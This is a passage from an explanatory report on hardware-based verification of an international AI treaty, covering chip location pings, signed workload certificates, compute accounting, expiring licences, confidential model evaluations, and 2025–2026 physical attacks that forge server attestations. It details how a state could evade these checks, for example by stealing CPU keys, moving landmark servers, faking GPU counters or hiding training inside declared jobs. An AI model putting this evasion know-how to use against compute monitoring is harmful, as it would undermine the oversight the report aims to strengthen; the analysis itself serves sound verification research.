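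The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, up from 180 days in the original bill (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The requirement therefore might not take effect until December 2027. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but Rehman estimates that these might take about four years to arrive.

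The committee's version would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanisms, or periodic audits of the site, so it does not require timed signals. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the text does not require the audits to be random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors came. The fact sheet from the bill's supporters, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation.

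If the Act passes, it could help a later treaty by giving chipmakers a reason to build location checks and test them in many countries. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it would help verify a treaty. But the Act applies only to chips sent abroad or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not help China check the chips in American data centres, which a treaty would have to cover.

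### What a landmark network would cost

The most recent study of costs and methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen), published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study assesses each method by whether the results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily officials can repeat the check.

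CSET favours timed pings run from one central system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It considers pings more robust than other remote ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections, or inspections in which owners send chips in by post. Pings are also cheaper than physical inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

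Brass and Aarne were more optimistic in 2024. They thought a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough, because most places where companies install AI chips are far from any restricted country. They estimated, very tentatively, that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 40 landmarks would cost $900,000 over three years.

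A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher. It assumes 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimates differ in both the number of landmarks and the price of each. Brass and Aarne wanted only to show that chips were outside restricted countries, and their figures for server costs were rough.

Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the cost of the hardware, since it would buy only about 400 H100s at $30,000 each. The cost of the landmarks is therefore unlikely to stop a treaty from using this method. The engineering work on the GPUs' firmware would cost more, as would sending inspectors to sites when chips failed the check.

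CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but doesn't present them as proof of compliance. An export agency can accept that, because catching some smugglers is better than catching none. A state that had stopped its own AI projects in return for a rival's promise would probably want stronger evidence of compliance.

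### Finding a building instead of a country

Verifying a treaty would require locating chips much more precisely than enforcing export controls does. An export-control official needs to know that a chip is outside China, while an American treaty verifier would need to know that it is inside a particular declared building in China. A Chinese verifier would need the same for buildings in the United States.

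Suppose a prover has a declared data centre and a hidden one 20 km away. A landmark at the declared site could distinguish them only if replies arrived within 0.2 milliseconds, the time a signal travelling at 200 km per millisecond takes to cover 20 km and return. That leaves very little time for the GPU to sign the nonce and for the server to pass the messages on. At the 32 km accuracy that Voltgrid News attributes to CSET, the verifier could not tell the two sites apart.

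Timed signals could still show that chips remained in the right region, which would stop a prover from moving them to a remote desert site or another country. The verifier would need other evidence, such as inspections or cameras, to show which building they were in. It could visit each site once to record the chips and use frequent pings afterward to check that none had gone far.

The prover would also be a more capable opponent. Brass and Aarne place treaty verification among the hardest cases, where attackers have large resources and do not mind being discovered. They say it would need provably secure hardware or software. A state that had signed a treaty would usually care a great deal about being discovered, since the other side might withdraw, but it could easily afford private cables.

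### Who would run the landmarks

NVIDIA operates the software in its own system. For export enforcement, CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the American export-control agency, run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. This would not suit a treaty, because China would have no reason to trust a landmark operator that the United States had approved.

Each side could instead install its own landmarks on the other's territory. An export system mostly avoids this because its landmarks can stand in friendly countries, out of a smuggler's reach. Brass and Aarne warn that an adversary can more easily take over landmarks inside its own country, and they cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Some methods can tolerate a minority of compromised landmarks, but a prover might have access to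 every landmark in its territory.

A prover could also secretly move the verifier's landmark server, unaltered, to a hidden data centre. The GPUs there would then reply quickly and appear to be in the right place. The verifier could guard against this by having its landmarks time one another, because a landmark moved 500 km away from its neighbours could not reply to them as fast as before. At least one landmark would need to be somewhere the prover could not enter, possibly an embassy or consulate.

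### A prover that controls the network

Chinese networks are difficult to measure from outside, even when nobody is cheating. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that China's internet filtering and network structure may cause long delays and unusual routes. The delays hardly matter for catching smugglers, since a slow reply is already suspicious. But under a treaty, the chips in China would be there legally, and the verifier would want to confirm their location, which slow replies make harder.

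Brass and Aarne report an average round-trip time between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could travel up to 35,600 km each way in that time. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location. The verifier would have to put landmarks inside China, close to the data centres.

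A government that controls the network can slow or block messages and blame congestion or a security filter, but it can't make a distant chip reply faster than the physical limit allows. A treaty could therefore make the prover responsible for fast replies. It might require the prover to provide a direct line from each declared site to the nearest landmark, and to accept an inspection if the chips there repeatedly missed the deadline. This would be a small demand on a country already building large data centres, and an honest prover would have good reason to agree, because fast replies would spare it some inspections.

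The prover could also use a direct line to cheat, by running a private cable from a hidden site to the same landmark. The cable would help only if the hidden site was within the permitted distance. The verifier could limit this by making the deadline as short as the GPUs' signing time allows.

### Sites with no outside connection

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Military and intelligence sites are the most likely examples, and a treaty on powerful AI might need to cover them. A landmark outside such a site cannot reach the chips inside. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by letting officials accept site audits instead.

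A treaty verifier could put a landmark inside the building. The landmark would send nonces to the GPUs over the site's internal network, time the replies and store the results until inspectors collected them. The short distance would also improve precision. The prover would worry that the landmark might record secrets or carry malicious software, so it would want to examine the landmark and restrict it to sending nonces and receiving signatures. The verifier would need to check that no long cable ran from the internal network to another site.

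Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring machines regularly check that the others are still present. These checks show that the machines have stayed together, but not where they are. If inspectors had already confirmed the location, they could use the machines' records at the next visit to see whether any machine had left since. To escape detection, a prover would have to move the whole group at once, which is much harder to hide than moving a few servers.

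### Chips that never answer

Timed signals cannot detect or locate a chip whose owner never connects it, so a prover could hide 20,000 GPUs while every declared one passed its checks. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline, but an export agency at least has sales records that show the chip existed and who bought it.

A treaty could draw on similar records for NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA certifies a key for each GPU that supports confidential computing, so it should be able to list every such GPU it has made. The verifier could compare that list with the GPUs that reply and ask the two sides to account for the rest. Some would have failed or be in storage. Others would be smuggled chips whose owners nobody knows. CSET calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers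 with the company's chips are being smuggled into China (Faisal). A treaty would therefore begin with some GPUs missing, and the verifier could not tell how many of them the Chinese government could find if it wanted to.

Chips that China designs and makes itself would not appear on NVIDIA's list. *Location Verification for AI Chips* leaves them out, which is reasonable for a system meant to enforce American export controls. Under a treaty, these chips would count towards China's total computing power, but they could reply to a landmark only if their makers had given them suitable keys and firmware. An American verifier would also need production records from Chinese factories, and some way to check that those records were complete.

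## Proving use: signed records of what a chip has run

A verifier that had located all of a prover's GPUs would still not know what they were computing. Baker and colleagues therefore propose hardware-backed workload certificates, which are records of a chip's work that the chip itself signs. A certificate might attest that particular code and data produced a particular trained model, or that a certain model generated a piece of text from a given prompt.

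An ordinary attestation report identifies a chip's firmware. A workload certificate would add a history of what ran on top of that firmware. This would require new system software (firmware and an operating system) for the AI chips and the CPUs that direct them, and only partial versions of that software exist. The proposal also depends on secure boot that the prover can't secretly disable.

### How a workload certificate would work

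Suppose a prover wants to train a language model on 10,000 GPUs. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover declares the job. It states whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory or which data packets will hold the model's weights (the numbers a model learns), the training data and any data from users. The code that the prover loads onto the CPUs counts as its declaration of code.
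2. While the job runs, the system software examines the code and the data. It either checks the declaration immediately or logs what the verifier will need to check it later.
3. The chip signs a certificate that covers the log or the result of the check.
4. The verifier tests the certificate confidentially. It can do this with confidential computing or on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides physically guard.

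The verifier can also test whether the model meets the treaty's rules. If the rules required every powerful model to pass a test of whether it helps people make weapons, the verifier could run that test on the certified weights. The verifier would also need to know that the prover had submitted the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests confirming that the code and weights in the test match those used in training or deployment. If the test, training and deployment all had certificates, the verifier could compare hashes of the weights.

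In these tests, the prover doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the verifier doesn't want to reveal its questions in case the prover trains a model specifically to answer them. Confidential computing could hide both. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something as short as "pass" or "fail", so that the verifier can't use its questions to extract the model.

A prover might also mix ordinary chips into a cluster of chips that produce certificates. The ordinary chips could exchange data without logging it, or an ordinary CPU could send a GPU instructions that never reach the log. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that its neighbours are running the agreed software. Alternatively, the main CPU could list every chip in the certificate, so the verifier would notice an addition or omission.

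### Checking that a certificate is accurate

A certificate is accurate if the declared job ran as described. A set of certificates is complete if no job is missing from it.

A verifier can check a record's accuracy by repeating part of the work. During training, the prover saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The match may be only approximate, because two runs of the same training code can give slightly different results.

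A match shows that the declared code and data could have produced those weights, but the verifier also has to rule out a forged history that passes the same test. Baker and colleagues would do this by requiring declarations to meet extra conditions that make forgery impractical, but they don't know which conditions would be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of proof of training as still needing research and development.

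Certificates from a secure chip would let the verifier rely less on re-running work, because the system software would have monitored the job as it ran. The verifier would then have to trust that software, and the hardware beneath it, to have monitored the job correctly.

### Checking that none is missing

A prover could obtain a certificate for a forbidden training run and then delete it. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to make this detectable:

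- **Secure storage.** The chip keeps a running count of its certificates in memory that the prover can't alter, for example by burning fuses. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a signed count. If the count is 41 and the prover has handed over 40 certificates, one is missing.
- **Secure memory.** The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory and stays switched on. To confirm that it has never lost power, the verifier can give it a secret password at start-up and ask for it back later.
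- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate states how much computing the job used. The verifier adds up the certificates and compares the sum with everything the chips could have done.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip regularly sends out its certificates and limits its own functions if it doesn't receive confirmation that they arrived.

Secure storage and secure memory work only while the agreed system software is running. If a prover managed to start a chip with other software, the chip would create no certificates and the count would stay the same. Compute accounting could still reveal this, because the chip's hours would be missing from the total. Baker and colleagues suggest using several of the methods together.

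### Accounting for every GPU-hour

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 GPUs, and the verifier wants to account for a 30-day month (720 hours). The prover submits certificates for 6.7 million GPU-hours.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10,000 GPUs × 720 hours | 7.2 million GPU-hours |
| Certified time | Sum of all certificates | 6.7 million GPU-hours |
| Unexplained time | 7.2 million − 6.7 million | 0.5 million GPU-hours |
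| Most that could fit in the gap | 500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second | About 7 × 10^23 operations |

The last row assumes that each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic speed for an H100 in training.

The gap is about 7% of the month's GPU-hours. Broken GPUs, crashed jobs and servers taken offline for repairs could explain all of it. The prover could equally have used about 700 GPUs all month for something it didn't declare, or all 10,000 for 50 hours.

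Whether the gap matters depends on what the treaty forbids. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a former American rule that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In the unexplained time, the prover could complete less than 1% of such a run. At that rate, it would need almost 12 years to finish one in secret. With similar gaps at 20 data centres of this size, it would need only seven months. A treaty that also restricted smaller jobs, such as further training of an existing model, might have to treat even one month's gap as a possible violation.

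Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that there are too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. This becomes harder as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, because a number of unverified chip-hours that is harmless this year might later be enough to train a dangerous model. Better methods for training across distant data centres would also make it easier to combine small numbers of unverified chip-hours from different sites.

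The verifier also needs to check the certified hours. Suppose a prover certifies a million GPU-hours for a job that needed only 600,000. The prover could have used the other 400,000 hours for something else, yet they would look accounted for. The verifier therefore needs to estimate how long each job should have taken on that hardware. It also has to guard against overclocking, which runs a chip above its normal speed so that it does more work per hour.

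The calculation also depends on knowing that there are 10,000 GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues warn about selective reporting, in which a prover omits some of the chips used in a training run from its report. Compute accounting therefore needs a complete registry of chips.

### Why existing counters are weak evidence

NVIDIA's GPUs already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy they are, and software can read these measurements without slowing the GPU down. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether such readings can reveal training. They collected nine readings per second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, and used them to develop a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

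The researchers also tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the GPU down or mixing training with inference. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, even when the disguise was new to it. It did worse when the evader had studied an earlier version of it, with accuracy between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar disguises of this kind.

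These results show that the readings are informative, but the experiment assumed that nobody had falsified them. Under a treaty, the prover has administrator access to every server. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that an administrator can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. A prover could record a week of ordinary inference and submit those readings while training a forbidden model.

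Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three additions that would make the readings trustworthy. The monitoring software would need a way to read the counters without interference from the administrator. The chip would have to sign the readings along with a nonce, and secure boot would have to protect the monitoring software. NVIDIA might be able to provide some of these additions through a firmware update.

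Even genuine readings would give a treaty verifier limited information. They might show that a GPU spent March on training, but not which model it trained or whether the treaty allowed that training. They would be most useful for checking certificates, for instance if a prover declared a month of inference but the readings looked like training.

Monfared and colleagues tested a method that avoids the counters. A challenger sends the GPU small computing tasks at random times and measures how long each one takes. A GPU that is busy with other work tends to respond more slowly. The method needs no trusted hardware, but the tasks use power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, with no guarantee against a determined cheat.

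Another option is to measure the GPU's supply current with an external sensor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this to an NVIDIA H200, using recordings that include training hidden within declared inference work. A prover can't falsify the sensor's readings through software, but somebody has to install the sensors and protect them from tampering.

### Licences that run out

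Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that a chipmaker might add to existing chips through firmware. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the steps by which a chip keeps time). The chip works as follows:

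1. After secure boot, it looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity and a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
2. It permanently records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence again.
3. It counts down the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. On a GPU that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, that would last just under eight days.

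The design depends heavily on secure boot, because an owner who loaded firmware without the licence check could ignore the whole system. The chip also has to reject the chipmaker's older firmware, which has a valid signature but no licence check. This requires rollback protection, which enforces a minimum version number like the one in Caliptra's fuses. The regulator would want a signed report of that number from each chip, as proof that the owner had installed the new firmware and could no longer return to the old version. Petrie notes that chipmakers might have to add the number to their attestation reports.

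The chip also needs somewhere safe to record used licences, because an owner who could restore an earlier record could keep reusing the same licence. The H100's product documentation mentions firmware checks and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that the chip has suitable memory. It's unclear how much is free. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If it had 100 and each licence used one, eight-day licences would last about two years and monthly licences about eight. But longer licences would also let a smuggled chip work for longer.

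If the chip has no room for a permanent record, it could generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This would prevent the reuse of old signatures, but every restart would need a reply from the regulator.

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips might have it within a year. These are rough guesses made without access to the chips' internal designs. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, for example by interfering with the signals that count clock cycles. Such attacks may be too difficult to repeat on thousands of chips, but that assumption is more reasonable for smugglers than for a state.

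Under a treaty, licensing could ensure that the records are complete if the verifier renewed a chip's licence only after receiving that chip's certificates. But neither the United States nor China would want the other to be able to shut down its data centres by withholding licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of them. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the prover grants its own licences, but only from a few designated chips whose communications the verifier monitors. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not refuse any.

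### Prototypes that record training

The closest working example of a workload certificate is AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the security company Mithril Security released in 2024. It uses a TPM to link a model to the code and data that produced it. The TPM first records the server's start-up software, as usual. According to Mithril Security, AICert then adds the training inputs and the final weights to the TPM's last two registers. A signed quote covers all of these, so someone who later receives the model can check its weights against the certificate.

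*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert as a proof of concept. It can certify only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and it ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data. No outside party had audited it.

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that someone has to check the contents of both separately. Aguirre and Millet's further claim that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that a developer hadn't introduced a backdoor is therefore too strong. AICert's trust model also includes the cloud provider, which is a poor fit for a treaty, as it was in Rezabek and colleagues' system.

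*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent prototype that covers training from the beginning and on several GPUs. Liu and Sharma built it to help machine-learning researchers check one another's claims without repeating expensive experiments. At each training step, the software records short fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the internal state of the training algorithm. It links these records in a chain, so that changing one would invalidate the chain. It also repeats a random sample of the steps to confirm that the declared training code gives the recorded results.

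Repeating randomly chosen steps can catch cheating with little computation. If a developer falsified 300 steps and the system repeated each step with a probability of 1%, it would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. A developer who falsified only one step would usually escape this check. The fingerprints make such an escape harder, because a change to the weights that doesn't show up in a fingerprint has to affect a large number of them.

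Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters (weights), including models split across several GPUs. In a test with about 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This overhead is modest, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody has shown that it stays this low for them.

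The system was not built for a treaty. Its records rely on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program, but a state with skilled engineers might well be able to. A hardware root of trust could offer better protection if it held the signing key and attested the recording software. The records also cover only the run in question, so they wouldn't reveal a second run on the same chips.

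Other prototypes also combine trusted hardware with records of training. *Atlas* (2025) stores evidence about each stage of a model's development in transparency logs, which make later changes detectable. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is for older GPUs that lack confidential computing. A trusted program on the CPU holds the model and leaves the heavy calculation to an untrusted GPU, then checks a random sample of the GPU's work by repeating it. This approach might help a verifier check older chips, but it was designed for one kind of privacy-protecting training.

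### Pilots of confidential evaluation

Organisations have made more progress with the last step of the protocol, in which a verifier tests a model without seeing it. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran a small pilot with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how Anthropic supplied a model and the institute test questions. Both sides approved the code, and the test then ran on an H100 in confidential mode.

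Neither side risked any real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which is public, and the test data was a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the job.

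The first test with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

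Each side might also want to hide some of its code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while reassuring the other side that the hidden code won't leak that side's data. The software confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the protected environment.

The Gemini pilot didn't fully achieve this. Google's model relied on proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code as a result, but agreed to go ahead. It also couldn't rebuild the protected environment's operating system to confirm its measurements, because each build requires a private signing key. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

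Google owned the model, ran the data centre and helped confirm that the test was genuine. That was acceptable for a pilot between partners, but a rival state would probably reject this arrangement. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to address these weaknesses in later work.

The pilot also used a single H100. NVIDIA's newer hardware supports confidential computing across many GPUs, but Trask, Messing and colleagues list evaluation on large clusters as the next milestone. They say most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review, and computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Both the agreements and the review would probably take longer between two governments that distrust each other.

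The American government is also interested in the method. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

In all these pilots, the developer chose which model to submit, and no one checked what the developer's other chips were doing. The pilots are good evidence that a verifier could test a declared model confidentially, but they don't address whether a developer has declared everything its chips ran.

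### Recognising disguised models and data

Workload certificates also require the system software to recognise what the chips are working on. A prover might declare a permitted job that secretly contains a forbidden one. The certificate would correctly identify the code and data by their hashes, and re-running the job would give the same result. Compute accounting wouldn't expose the forbidden job either, because the certificate would account for all the job's GPU-hours. In the earlier example, the verifier might investigate the 0.5 million unexplained hours while the violation was in the 6.7 million certified ones.

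Baker and colleagues warn that software can't assume that whatever enters a cluster is the training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model. They list this as an unsolved problem. A prover could encode a model's weights in output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster. Comparing hashes doesn't help, because a disguised file has a different hash from the original.

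The software could look for typical signs of training instead. For example, chips that train a model together regularly exchange and combine information about its weights, and the finished weights are normally the main output. The treaty could also require developers to organise their code and data in a standard format, which would make legitimate jobs easier to recognise and unusual ones more suspicious. But developers often change their methods, so the verifier would have to keep updating the format or investigate many harmless jobs.

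Large clusters make this harder because no single chip handles the whole job. O'Gara and colleagues point out that only some of the GPUs in a training run may read the input data, while others work on intermediate results. To identify the data and the model, the verifier would have to combine records from many chips and confirm that they belonged to the same job.

The checks could be fixed programs, but their designers would have to anticipate every disguise. Baker and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could investigate more flexibly, though they would learn some of the prover's secrets. An AI auditor could also adapt its questions to what it found, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards. They would first have to agree on an AI system they both trusted.

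They would also have to decide how much of the checking method to publish. Outside experts can find flaws in a public method, but so can a prover that wants to evade it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the checks and keeping others secret. A prover would probably object to secret software examining its most valuable models, unless the prover could strictly limit what information left the data centre.

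## Physical attacks that exposed attestation keys in servers

A signed report can be trusted only if the signing key is secret. In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on server CPUs, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let them forge attestations from Intel or AMD hardware. Each attack required no more than about $1,000 of equipment. The researchers had to open the server, which a treaty's prover can do at any time.

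### What the researchers obtained

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from an Intel server in "fully trusted status", SecurityWeek reports, so a verifier would have had no warning. The key belonged to SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. An attacker could use it to sign any SGX report they liked, according to The Hacker News (2025). Extracting the key took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media.

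Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which was cheaper still. KU Leuven puts the cost of the hardware at less than €50. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) describe extracting the Intel key that underlies SGX attestation and forging reports from AMD servers with fully updated firmware. The attack also defeated AMD's existing firmware defences against BadRAM, the team's 2024 attack, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

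Both attacks applied to servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also works on current servers. The researchers report that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. With the Intel key they extracted, they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX, the technology that protects confidential virtual machines on Intel servers. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

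In a later attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server chips with the current version of AMD's protection. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a key stolen from old firmware is useless once the owner updates. The root secret yields the keys for every version, so an attacker who has it can claim to be running whichever firmware the verifier wants to see.

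| Attack | Processors affected | What it exposed | Equipment | Access | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | SGX attestation key | About $1,000 | Inside the server, or in the supply chain | Outside the scope of protection |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Intel provisioning key; forged AMD reports | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Outside the scope of protection |
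| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; software keys on AMD | Under $1,000 | Inside the server | Outside scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD EPYC Milan | Root secret for attestation keys | None beyond the server | Full control of the server's software and firmware | No action necessary |

The WireTap cost comes from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, and the list of affected Xeons comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said the last attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That explanation does not make the secret in an installed Milan processor any safer, though it may satisfy customers who have moved to newer chips.

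Attacks have also compromised trusted platform modules (TPMs). In 2023, the faulTPM attack compromised AMD's firmware TPMs. Shen and Qin describe the targets as consumer-grade processors and note that attacks of this type usually require opening the computer's case, so faulTPM is stronger evidence about firmware TPMs than about AI servers. TPM-FAIL needed no physical access, according to Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, so locks and guards would not have stopped it.

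### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA GPUs

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and used the stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's part of the evidence. The attack worked on both applications they tried, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model.

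The researchers do not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, forging a GPU's signature or changing a GPU's measurements. The borrowed attestation was genuine, but the attack misrepresented which computer it came from. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' disclosure.

The 2025 attacks also worked on data in a server's separate memory modules. An H100 has its memory inside the chip package, where the equipment used in those attacks could not reach it. A state laboratory might be able to open the package, but none of these results demonstrates such an attack.

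For a treaty, TEE.fail therefore weakens proof of use more than proof of location. A timed reply depends on the GPU's own key, which the attack did not expose, but evidence about the driver and the program comes from the CPU. A prover with a stolen CPU key could produce a report that lists the agreed training code and carries only valid signatures, even though the server ran something else.

### Why makers leave out physical attacks

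Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings, but both said they had never promised that their products would withstand someone with physical access. AMD wrote in its bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it "does not plan to provide mitigations".

Confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, but physical attacks are an exception. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's design assumes the provider might attack through the server's software but not through its hardware. This assumption is sensible for a cloud customer, because a hacker or rogue administrator can attack thousands of machines remotely through software, while a physical attack requires someone to reach the right server in a guarded building with the right equipment. Rezabek (2026) also notes that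 in a conventional cloud the parties are either the same company or have commercial agreements they can enforce in court.

Customers also wanted a large encrypted memory more than they wanted physical protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, encrypted memory in a way that avoided this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes. That is too little for running a large AI model. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that the server version could cover up to a terabyte.

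This arrangement fails when the machine's owner is the likely attacker. Some blockchain networks already let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, and the owner can make money by cheating. BuilderNet, one of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke, processes millions of dollars a month. Its operators had relied on attestation so that they would not have to trust the hardware's owners, and a treaty would rely on it for the same reason.

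*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: keeping a computation private, proving what software is running, and proving who has physical custody of the machine. Attestation proves what software is running. Cloud customers rely on a contract to establish custody, but a treaty verifier has no such contract, and the prover has custody of the machine.

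### How far a prover could scale the attack

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could not carry out laboratory attacks on thousands of chips one at a time, because they would cost too much. That seems right for attacks that use microscopes and ion beams, but it is much less convincing for attacks on the CPUs beside the GPUs.

Sakurai points out that the CPU maker's certificate ties each key to the identifier of one chip, so an attacker can use a stolen key to imitate only the machine it came from. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, the prover would have to attack all 1,250 to get false reports from every server. At 45 minutes each, this would take about 940 hours, or less than three weeks of ordinary shifts for ten technicians. Preparation would add to this, and newer CPUs may take longer than the ones in the WireTap research. But a few months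 of technicians' wages would be very unlikely to deter a state that was prepared to hide a training run.

### Revoking keys and vouching for machines

Revoking a leaked key's certificate is easy when the leak affects one machine and somebody knows about it. In the treaty case, probably only the prover would know. The server in the WireTap experiment had a clean status throughout.

A verifier could go further and reject every processor with the weakness. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server TEEs then on sale, so rejecting them all would leave hardly any servers that could attest. Owners cannot repair the affected processors either. Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing CPUs encrypt memory, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026.

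Several newer schemes try to establish who has custody of a server instead. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that guards a server signs a certificate for the CPU's identifier, and a verifier accepts reports only from CPUs with such a certificate. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. Treaty inspectors could issue these certificates themselves and withdraw one without waiting for the chipmaker.

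The weak point is Sakurai's explicit assumption that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. A certificate from inspectors would show that they had once approved a particular CPU, but not that the prover had not tampered with it since, so somebody would still have to watch the hardware.

### Seals, enclosures and cameras
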